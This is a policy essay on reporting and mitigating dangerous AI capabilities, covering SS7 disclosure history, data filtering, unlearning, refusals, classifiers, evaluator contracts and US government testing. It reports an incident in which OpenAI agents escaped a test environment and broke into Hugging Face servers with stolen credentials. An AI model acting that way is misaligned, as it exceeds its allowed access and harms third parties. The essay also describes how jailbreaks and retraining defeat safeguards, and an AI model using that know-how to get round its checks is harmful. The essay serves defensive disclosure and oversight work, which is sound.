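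The public has been warned about SS7 repeatedly. In December 2008 the German researcher Tobias Engel showed a hacker conference in Berlin how to find a phone's approximate location from its number. In December 2014 Engel and another researcher, Karsten Nohl, showed that attackers could also intercept calls and texts. In January 2017 thieves used SS7 to rob bank customers in Germany. They had already stolen the customers' banking passwords, so they needed only the one-time code that the bank texted to approve each transfer. They redirected the texts to themselves and emptied the accounts.

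### Years of voluntary countermeasures

Each operator can filter suspicious signals at the edge of its own network. For example, a firewall can reject a message that places a customer in Brazil if the phone was in Paris five minutes earlier. An FCC advisory committee recommended firewalls, filtering and monitoring in March 2017, and suggested that phone companies encourage customers to use encryption. The big US carriers told the FCC in 2018 that they had put such measures in place.

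In March 2024, the FCC was still asking carriers whether anyone had used the flaws since 2018 to track their customers. David Simpson, a former head of the FCC's public safety bureau, complained that nobody knew whether the voluntary approach was "even making a dent" (Inside Cybersecurity, 2024, *FCC reviews comments on 'SS7' security implementation*). In January 2025, the FCC ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception, and it proposed detailed rules. Under new leadership, it withdrew both that November, calling the ruling unlawful and ineffective and pointing to carriers' voluntary commitments (Federal Register, 2025). A Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would also rely on voluntary practices (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*).

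Britain has gone further. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2024) records that the telecoms regulator banned the leasing of British global titles in April 2025, after finding that the industry's own measures had not stopped malicious signalling. Existing leases had to end by 22 April 2026, except for two uses that could continue until October, according to Mobile Europe. The ban should make Britain a less convenient source of attacks, but it can't stop anyone from renting an address in another country, and it doesn't change the protocol.

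In June 2022, a report commissioned by CISA also found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telephone networks, including SS7. CISA shared it with federal agencies and members of Congress but kept it from the public until the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) obtained a redacted copy through a lawsuit in November 2026. Kevin Briggs, a former CISA official who helped commission the report, said superiors had blocked publication because it would harm the agency's relationship with the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026). CISA said it had not adopted the recommendations because the report made technical claims without the information needed to verify them. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, said the report contained nothing new and that 4G and 5G networks do not use SS7. But in 2024 the FCC described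 SS7 and Diameter as still the foundation of mobile networks, especially for roaming.

Senator Ron Wyden probably overstates the case when he argues that publication in 2022 would have given Congress time to prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks, in which suspected Chinese spies broke into at least nine US telecoms companies. Two former officials told Bloomberg that the hackers did not get in through SS7, though one said they had used it for early reconnaissance. Congress had also failed to impose security standards despite 14 years of public demonstrations of SS7's flaws. Still, attackers had known about those flaws for years, so it is hard to see whom the secrecy protected apart from the carriers.

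### Who could act on the news

Horn could tell the few companies that designed the affected processors and the few more that wrote the operating systems and browsers. The embargo gave them time to prepare mitigations and a sensible date to publish, even though a full fix was years away. If they had stayed silent until safer chips replaced the old ones, attackers would almost certainly have found the flaws first. When a full fix is that far off, the timing of an embargo should depend on the measures people can take in the meantime, and those who have to carry them out need to be told before the embargo ends.

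No equivalent group could fix SS7. Hundreds of operators would have to replace it together, and one that switched alone would lose its connections to the rest. An operator that leased out a global title also earned money from it, while the harm fell mostly on other companies' customers, so its *λ*, the share of the damage it bore, was close to zero. Publicity could not change this, though it did let people protect themselves, for instance by using encrypted messaging or no longer relying on codes sent by text. Ofcom made progress on the leasing of global titles because it could ban it.

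A dangerous capability confined to one company's unreleased model is closer to Spectre, since the company can restrict access while defenders prepare. If many developers have the capability, or anyone can download it, the problem looks more like SS7. Telling a government may then achieve little unless the agency notified has power over the people who could reduce the risk. CISA had the report on SS7 for four years but could not order telephone companies to act on it.

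## What counts as fixing a dangerous capability

Someone who reports a software flaw can check the patch by running the attack again, and can close the report if the attack fails. An equivalent test for a dangerous capability would involve giving a skilled attacker the model, with time and money to modify it, and checking whether it still helps them more than what they could get elsewhere. Few of the fixes available to developers would pass. Most of them keep dangerous users from reaching the capability, which can lower the risk a great deal, but only until those users find a way around the restrictions.

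### Filtering the training data

The most direct remedy is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They compiled a list of terms typical of research that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of the main training set. They trained models from scratch with and without the filter.

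The researchers measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless biology that stands in for knowledge useful in making weapons. A model could score 46 percent by always picking the longest answer, so they removed questions that models could guess and also ran a version that did not show the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss in other subjects.

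The team next tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens (fragments of text), over ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. However, they could still use dangerous information included in their input, and no combination of defences stopped every attack the team tried.

Ten thousand steps is also less computing than it sounds. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to undo the filter would cost less than $100. Getting the data is probably the bigger obstacle. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and actually dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

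For specialised biology models that obstacle is lower, because most of the relevant data is public. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. The models predicted the properties of viral proteins less well but did about as well on other proteins, and the gap widened as the models grew. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance and cost under $80 even for the largest model. The tests measured prediction, not the ability to cause harm. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* also warns that harmful knowledge may persist inside filtered models.

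Responding to a report by filtering the training data requires the developer to train the model again. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but no small set of documents accounts for Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

A developer that plans ahead may be able to avoid retraining. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to a model and steered what it learned about virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics mostly into the matching module. Switching off a module then removes most of that skill, so one training run can replace several runs on filtered data. Models with a module switched off resisted attempts to restore the skill about as well as models trained on filtered data, but only when the attacker had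 little data. The largest model had 5 billion parameters, so it is not yet known whether the method works in frontier models.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is the closest thing to a patch, since a developer can apply it to a finished model. The developer usually trains the model further so that it does badly on examples of the dangerous knowledge but keeps its performance on everything else. Evaluators then test whether the knowledge comes back.

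A capability suppressed by unlearning usually returns when the model is modified. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had answered 70 percent of WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Unlearning lowered its scores to between 24 and 32 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. After the researchers modified the eight resulting models, seven rose to between 57 and 71 percent. The eighth reached only 36 percent, but it could barely write fluent text, so its method was hardly a success. Sixteen steps of further training were enough to undo the leading methods.

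Results from 2026 are a little better. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) still found no method that withstood retraining, and nearly all the biology performance returned after 200 steps. But in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model treated with a standard method went from 26 to 51 percent on WMDP-Bio after three rounds of relearning, while one treated with the paper's new method stayed at 26. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports less recovery with its own method. In the last two papers, the people who developed the defence also chose the attacks used to test it, and an outsider might find stronger ones.

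According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), existing unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge instead of erasing it. This can still be worthwhile if the developer keeps control of the model. A company that lets customers retrain its model on their own data could reapply the unlearning each time before giving them access to the retrained model. That would not help once someone had a copy of the model.

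### Refusals and classifiers

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, but the model still has the knowledge, so evaluators measure how often it refuses when people try to trick it. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

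Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that monitor a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier detects a restricted biology task, it sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers work similarly. Anthropic found that with them in place, Fable 5 did about as well on cyber tests as Opus 4.8, the older model that received the diverted requests. Some legitimate users also get the weaker model, which Anthropic accepts because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

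The best public evidence on how well such safeguards hold up comes from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). UK AISI's testers try to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, and they have found one in every system they tested. But the effort required has risen sharply. For biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading model's safeguards and over seven hours to defeat those of another model released six months later. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

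Seven hours is still only about one working day for one expert, and that was for a well-defended case. In another comparison, the same model's safeguards took five hours to defeat on biology and 10 minutes on a different kind of misuse. Those of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, took 20 minutes. More capable models were not noticeably better protected, and protection depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into the safeguards. A finder therefore needs a result for the specific capability in the report, from each route through which people can access the model, because a good average across all harmful requests could hide a serious gap.

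The number of hours experts need to jailbreak a model may become a less useful measure, because in February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A jailbreak rate measures only how often the model complied, so evaluators have to check separately whether its answers were correct and whether a novice could use them.

### Vetting users and withholding the model

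A developer can also keep the capability available and control who gets it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes one way to do this in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). The framework sorts tools by risk, sets criteria for legitimate users, and describes how to verify them. For hacking capabilities, OpenAI gives vetted defenders tiered access through a programme called Daybreak, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi.

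Users who pass vetting can still use all of the model's capabilities. One of them could misuse the model or lose control of their account. An evaluator can test the vetting by submitting applications that should be rejected and by checking whether the developer would notice suspicious use after approval.

AI may also weaken access controls on biological tools. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, warn that coding agents could help people modify biological tools or build harmful ones, so an attacker might not need the restricted original. Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, found that barriers built into the tools to stop AI agents from operating them are ineffective against today's agents.

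Withholding a model from general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, shrinks the group of users further. The developer still holds a working copy that an insider could misuse or a thief could steal, so the relevant tests are those of the developer's security. Withholding also becomes less effective over time. UK AISI notes that the cost of building a model with any given capability has fallen quickly, and other developers will eventually be able to afford one.

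### Strengthening defences outside the model

The delay is useful if people spend it preparing. UK AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between defenders learning of a capability and attackers being able to use it. During that period, software maintainers can patch the flaws a model has found. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence belongs to a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it, although this screening has gaps.

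These measures don't change the model, but they make its help less useful to an attacker. They are the only remedy that works against models the developer doesn't control. For example, OpenBSD's 27-year-old bug has been fixed, so no model can find it anymore.

The test of a fix should be how much protection people actually have. For software, this means counting the machines that have installed a patch. As PHP showed, this can be far fewer than the number that could install it. For DNA, an official could place harmless test orders that ought to trigger a check and record how many suppliers stop them. Neither measure would show that the wider threat had gone, because a hacker can use a flaw that nobody has patched, and screening protects only against people who have to order DNA from a company that screens orders.

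### How capability thresholds work

Developers of the most advanced models have their own rules for deciding when they have done enough. These usually appear in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the ideal version:

1. The developer decides how much risk it will accept.
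2. It chooses a measurable sign that a model could exceed that risk, such as a score on a biology test.
3. It states in advance how strong the safeguards must be if a model reaches that score.
4. If a model reaches the score and the safeguards fall short, the developer pauses development or deployment until they improve.

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general release because it judged that the safeguards had become robust enough.

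OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity works similarly. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that Astra reached it because, with suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI's response included stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model.

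When a model reaches a threshold, adding the required safeguards does not make it less capable. A developer can therefore comply fully with its framework while everything in a finder's report remains true. That may be reasonable, since the same biology that could help a terrorist could also help someone develop a vaccine. But the finder should record the safeguards as mitigation rather than a fix, because the danger returns if they fail or the developer relaxes them.

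Outsiders can also find it hard to tell whether a developer has complied. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more in practice than it has promised. Even so, a finder can't close a report just because a developer says it has met a standard that nobody else can check.

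### A graded standard

A finder and a developer could avoid arguing over the word "fixed" by using five grades: removed, blocked for most users, restricted to vetted users, outside defences strengthened, and nothing done.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports UK AISI's finding that non-experts using AI are almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. Suppose that an evaluator gets a similar result in a trial of an unreleased model, where 10 percent of novices succeed with the internet alone and 48 percent succeed with the model.

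| Grade | What the developer or others do | Evidence needed | What would reopen the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Retrain the model without the relevant virology | Novices do no better with the model than with the internet, even after outside experts try to restore the capability | A clear advantage in any later test, including one on a modified copy |
| Blocked for most users | Add refusals and classifiers to the public version | Outside experts' results against the biology safeguards, for every route to the model | A serious jailbreak, or a new route with weaker safeguards |
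| Restricted to vetted users | Give the full capability only to approved laboratories | Failed test applications, reviews of use and a security audit | Theft, misuse by an approved user, or a plan to admit more people |
| Outside defences strengthened | DNA suppliers tighten their checks | The share of suppliers that stop test orders | Suppliers relax their checks, or a new model helps people avoid them |
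| Nothing done | Leave the model and its availability as they are | A dated statement of the decision and the reasons | The report stays open |

"Removed" is the hardest grade to prove. Suppose that after retraining, six of 50 novices succeed with the model and five of 50 succeed without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +14 percentage points, so the model could still be more than doubling the success rate. A trial with 500 people in each group and the same proportions would narrow the margin of error to about 4 points either way, but few evaluators could afford one.

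Automated tests are cheaper than human trials. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes one that compares AI agents with PhD biologists on some practical steps in assembling viral DNA. If a retrained model still did well on such a test, the evaluator could reject the "removed" grade without running a human trial. A poor result would be less conclusive, because the test covers only part of the work and the model might do better with more help.

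Only "removed" should close a report, and only for the model the evaluator tested. With "blocked", "restricted" or "outside defences strengthened", the finder could stop pressing for action but should agree with the developer on a date to test again. Six months would be a sensible maximum for blocked capabilities, given how much changed between the two models UK AISI compared. If there is a new version of the model, the test should happen sooner.

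The parties also need to agree on how severe a jailbreak must be to reopen a report, or even minor jailbreaks would reopen one. Anthropic and its partners in Glasswing, the company's programme for sharing Mythos Preview with defenders, have drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks. The parties could use a scale like this to set the threshold, provided that someone other than the developer applies it.

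The order of the grades is only a rough guide to safety. A model that 20 well-run laboratories can use is probably less dangerous than a public model with weak classifiers, even though "blocked" ranks above "restricted". A developer can also earn several grades at once, for instance by blocking a capability in the public version, offering it to vetted researchers and paying for better DNA screening. The finder should record each grade separately, since the others would still hold if one failed.

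## Testing agreements and what evaluators may disclose

Outside evaluators usually learn about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model because the developer let them test the model. The terms of that access affect how much they can find out and whom they can tell, and many of those terms are not public.

### Who tests models before release

US government testing began with agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2024 with NIST, CAISI's parent body. NIST was to receive major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's AI plan, and a spokesperson described both partnerships as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White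 House pivots toward safety*.

When CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement summarises the agreements but does not include their text. Six days later, the Commerce Department's own page about the new agreements had disappeared. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link first gave an error and later led to CAISI's general website.

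The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has written more about how it works. Its post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before it changed its name, describes the access it wants, the tests it runs and its security rules. For example, each main developer and each pre-release test has a code name, and staff see only the information their role requires. The post does not set out the institute's agreements with developers.

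Private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, usually work under contracts with developers. Apollo tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

### From access to publication

To find out whether an unreleased model can take over a hospital's computer network without human help, an evaluator needs a version that will try. A model with all its safeguards may refuse, which would hide what it can do. Developers frequently reduce or remove safeguards on the models they give CAISI. UK AISI asks for a version trained only to be helpful, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and a way to train the model further.

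Private evaluators often get less access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers often restrict evaluators to black-box access, which lets them send the model requests and read its answers but not examine its internal workings. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, so developers have a lot of discretion.

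The developer also controls how long the test lasts. UK AISI's post describes testing in stages, starting with automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If the results are worrying, specialists spend another week or two trying to draw out the capability by hand. A large jump in capability leads to testing by outside experts and sometimes trials with human volunteers, which can take several weeks. But Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, an evaluator might see the first signs of the hospital attack but be unable to tell how serious they were. UK AISI tries to save time by designing its tests and drafting its report before the model arrives.

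The evaluator then reports its findings to the developer. UK AISI aims to do this before the model's release, but it doesn't reveal its full testing method. It also wants guarantees that developers won't log its tests, presumably because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass. When it wrote the post, the institute was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might involve national security. For example, an official who knows from secret intelligence that a criminal group is targeting hospitals may be unable to explain to the developer why a result is so alarming.

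Other US agencies may learn of the finding almost as soon as CAISI does. Their evaluators can take part in CAISI's tests, and CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government who give it feedback. NIST's announcement leaves open whether a developer can object to this sharing, and whether an agency that learns of a capability must warn the people at risk. UK AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A private evaluator has no default channel to government agencies. If its confidentiality agreement covers the finding, it needs the developer's permission to tell a government, unless the contract or the law makes an exception.

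The developer then decides whether to release the model. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has regulatory powers of its own, so a developer could release the model even after hearing about the hospital attack. That would risk a worse relationship with the government and possibly an order under some other law.

The public mostly learns what evaluators found from the system card that a developer publishes with its model. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found little, or passed on its findings privately.

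In June 2026 Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because open findings help other researchers. Despite the pause, CAISI and UK AISI reported in July that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) quoted that result in a letter asking why officials had blocked other reports. The CAISI evaluations that Budd and Khanna mention are useful, but they are all of Chinese models, so they don't show the public what CAISI has found in American models under its agreements.

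A private evaluator's contract determines whether it can publish against a developer's wishes. If the developer may only correct errors and remove trade secrets, the evaluator can still publish a conclusion the developer dislikes. If the developer has to approve the text, it can block publication, although the evaluator can refuse to let the developer cite its work as reassurance. A right to remove trade secrets can also amount to a veto if the contract defines trade secrets broadly enough to include test results.

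### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which created another way for the US government to see models before release. The order directs several agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting CISA's director and White House officials. Those decisions are based on hacking ability, so the order's wording might not cover a model that is unremarkable at hacking but could guide a novice through making a biological virus.

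A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. According to Gizmodo, an earlier draft had a 90-day window. Thirty days would be enough for UK AISI's automated tests and much of its manual work, but probably not for a large trial with human volunteers.

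The order leaves the agencies to work out with developers the confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements that come with the access. The same section rules out using it to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or show the government a dangerous model and still release it on day 31. Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill that would make NSA review mandatory and penalise companies that refuse.

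The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that in August CISA recast the programme, called Gold Eagle, as a way to sort reports and remove duplicates before they reach an existing disclosure platform. Some commentators worry that CERT/CC could not handle the number of reports AI produces, or that attackers would target a platform holding so many unpatched flaws. In the hospital example, the clearinghouse could help repair the flaws the model had used, but it was not built to handle a report about the model itself.

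The White House says it finished the framework for reviewing models by its August deadline, but it has not published the framework. The Next Web reports that the framework isn't classified, although the tests and thresholds are. Companies invited to a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies will learn the details.

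Even those companies may struggle to check the rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in September, reports that officials did not let people at the meeting scan or photograph the final document, so companies are largely relying on memory. Its sources also said it was still unclear who reviews the models, and the framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly. Axios' earlier *Scoop* (2026), from 4 August, reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models. During a review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it.

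The secrecy is partly justified because a published test could help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds with secret assessment methods. De Mooy accepts that governments should review dangerous models, and proposes that the US government publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, give developers written reasons and let them appeal. Under this proposal, if the government reached no decision by a fixed date, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power.

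Publishing the categories would have few drawbacks. The release rule is harder to judge. It would stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely, but testing for a dangerous capability might take longer than the time limit allows, and the government may have no suitable power to ask for a longer test.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it independently. A board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that the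 company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed with the administration to hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They also committed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit. They have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

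An auditor that can report directly to the board is better placed than one that reports to the team that built the model. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the published commitments do not give it the right to take a finding to the government if the board ignores it. An auditor could also fulfil its role under the accord without testing a model's capabilities, since its task is to check whether the company's controls work.

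### Why evaluators have less leverage than bug hunters

An evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and will need it again for the next model. By contrast, Lachlan Davidson, who found the React flaw, could study the software without Meta's permission because anyone could download it.

Relying on developers for access gives even a conscientious evaluator a reason to stay quiet. If METR published a finding against one developer's wishes, that developer could stop working with it, and others might become more cautious about doing so. METR would then be less likely to catch a more dangerous capability later. Whether to speak out depends on how dangerous the present finding is and how much the evaluator expects to learn from future access. Evaluators can easily overestimate how much they will learn, because their income and reputation also depend on access.

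Bug hunters can face legal threats, but evaluators face an added risk because they have usually signed confidentiality agreements that a court could enforce. Their staff may also know things about the model that they could have learned only from the developer, which makes it hard to claim that they found the capability independently.

Publishing can also help attackers. An evaluator may know which requests get past the safeguards and where the classifiers are weak, and Charnock and colleagues list both as information that could help an adversary. This is a good reason to withhold methods, but a weaker reason to withhold the conclusion, particularly before release. Most criminals would gain little from knowing that a model they cannot use can attack a hospital, although a well-resourced government might try harder to steal the model.

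Evaluators have no customary disclosure deadline like Project Zero's 90 days. An evaluator that wants one has to negotiate it, probably while also asking for more access, and the developer may see the request for a deadline as a threat.

Outsiders can study a released model without special access, but they may have nowhere to report what they find. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI. Of these companies, 96 (36 percent) had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities specifically. Policies that dealt with AI mostly accepted reports of problems that look like conventional security flaws. Ninety percent accepted reports of model extraction, where an attacker copies a model by querying it, but only 27 percent accepted reports of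 jailbreaks and 45 percent accepted reports of harmful output.

The sample includes many companies that build applications or data tools. Companies that develop their own models typically had clearer rules, so frontier developers probably do better than these averages suggest. But a capability finding would not fit well into most of these policies. A model that breaks into a network when asked may be working as its developer intended, so the person reading the report could easily reject it as out of scope.

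### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators also depend on the developer's staff to explain how a system works and find the right records. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how freely those staff can talk.

In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the attack. Their report, released in late August, described the attack's scale and the agents' undesirable behaviour. The evaluators called their investigation "brief", but it shows that outsiders can publish embarrassing findings when a developer cooperates.

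About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides. Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigation. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. Balesni, who helped investigate the attack, says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies leaking anything and calls the stated reason a pretext. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

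OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also shared an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

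Neither side has published enough to establish what happened. OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss individual employees, and Wang's case seems to have had little to do with evaluators. But the dismissals could discourage other staff from helping evaluators even if all three were justified. An employee who knows that a colleague lost his job over contacts with METR, but not what he did wrong, will probably share less. OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing anyone's case by publishing its rules on what staff may tell an evaluator.

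### Possible remedies

One proposal is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Some software disclosure policies already include one, and Piao and colleagues cite earlier criticism of AI companies for failing to offer researchers the same protection. A safe harbour would help an independent researcher who wants to test a public model and fears a lawsuit. It would help METR or Apollo much less, because a developer could decline to invite them back without breaking its promise.

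Fixed deadlines would make it harder to keep a serious result quiet for long. A contract could require the evaluator to report such a result within days and the developer to respond by a certain date. It could also set a date for publishing a short summary. If these dates were agreed before the test, the evaluator would not have to demand them after finding something bad. However, as with other flaws that have no patch, a fixed publication date could do more harm than good if the model is already in use.

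A contractual right to tell a government would address the hospital example most directly. A workable clause might say:

1. The evaluator and developer agree before the test which results are serious enough to report.
2. If the evaluator gets such a result, it tells the developer in writing and allows five working days for a reply, or less if the release is sooner.
3. After that, the evaluator may notify one named government body, and gives the developer a copy of the notice.
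4. The notice describes the capability, the strength of the evidence and the developer's reply. It leaves out the model's design and any working method of attack.
5. The developer may not end the contract or withhold payment because of the notice.

Developers have real reasons for confidentiality. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of giving evaluators access, including model theft, stolen login details and accidental exposure. The paper drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had support from Google. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They consider leaks unlikely and think that ordinary measures such as temporary accounts and access logs can manage most of the risk.

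Most of these dangers come from giving an evaluator access at all, and the developer has already accepted them by the time there is a finding to report. A two-page notice to a government adds a much smaller risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could become a target, so the notice should leave out technical detail that the agency does not need. If the agency wants more, it can ask the developer.

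A false alarm could also do damage, for example by delaying a release or, if the notice leaked, frightening customers. This is a fair concern when evaluators have had only a few days with a model. The developer's right to reply helps, and requiring evaluators to state how confident they are would also help.

The bigger difficulty is getting developers to agree to the clause. If only METR insisted on it, a developer could hire a less demanding evaluator, and the ban on ending the contract would not oblige the developer to offer METR another. The clause would work much better if all the leading developers adopted it together. The signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, and they are due to hire their outside auditors by 31 December, so they could include such a clause in those contracts from the start.

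## Which government body receives a report

An evaluator whose contract lets it notify one government body has to decide which body to name. No US office is responsible for receiving reports of dangerous AI capabilities, and the laws that require developers to report safety problems mostly apply only after harm has occurred.

### A central desk for capability reports

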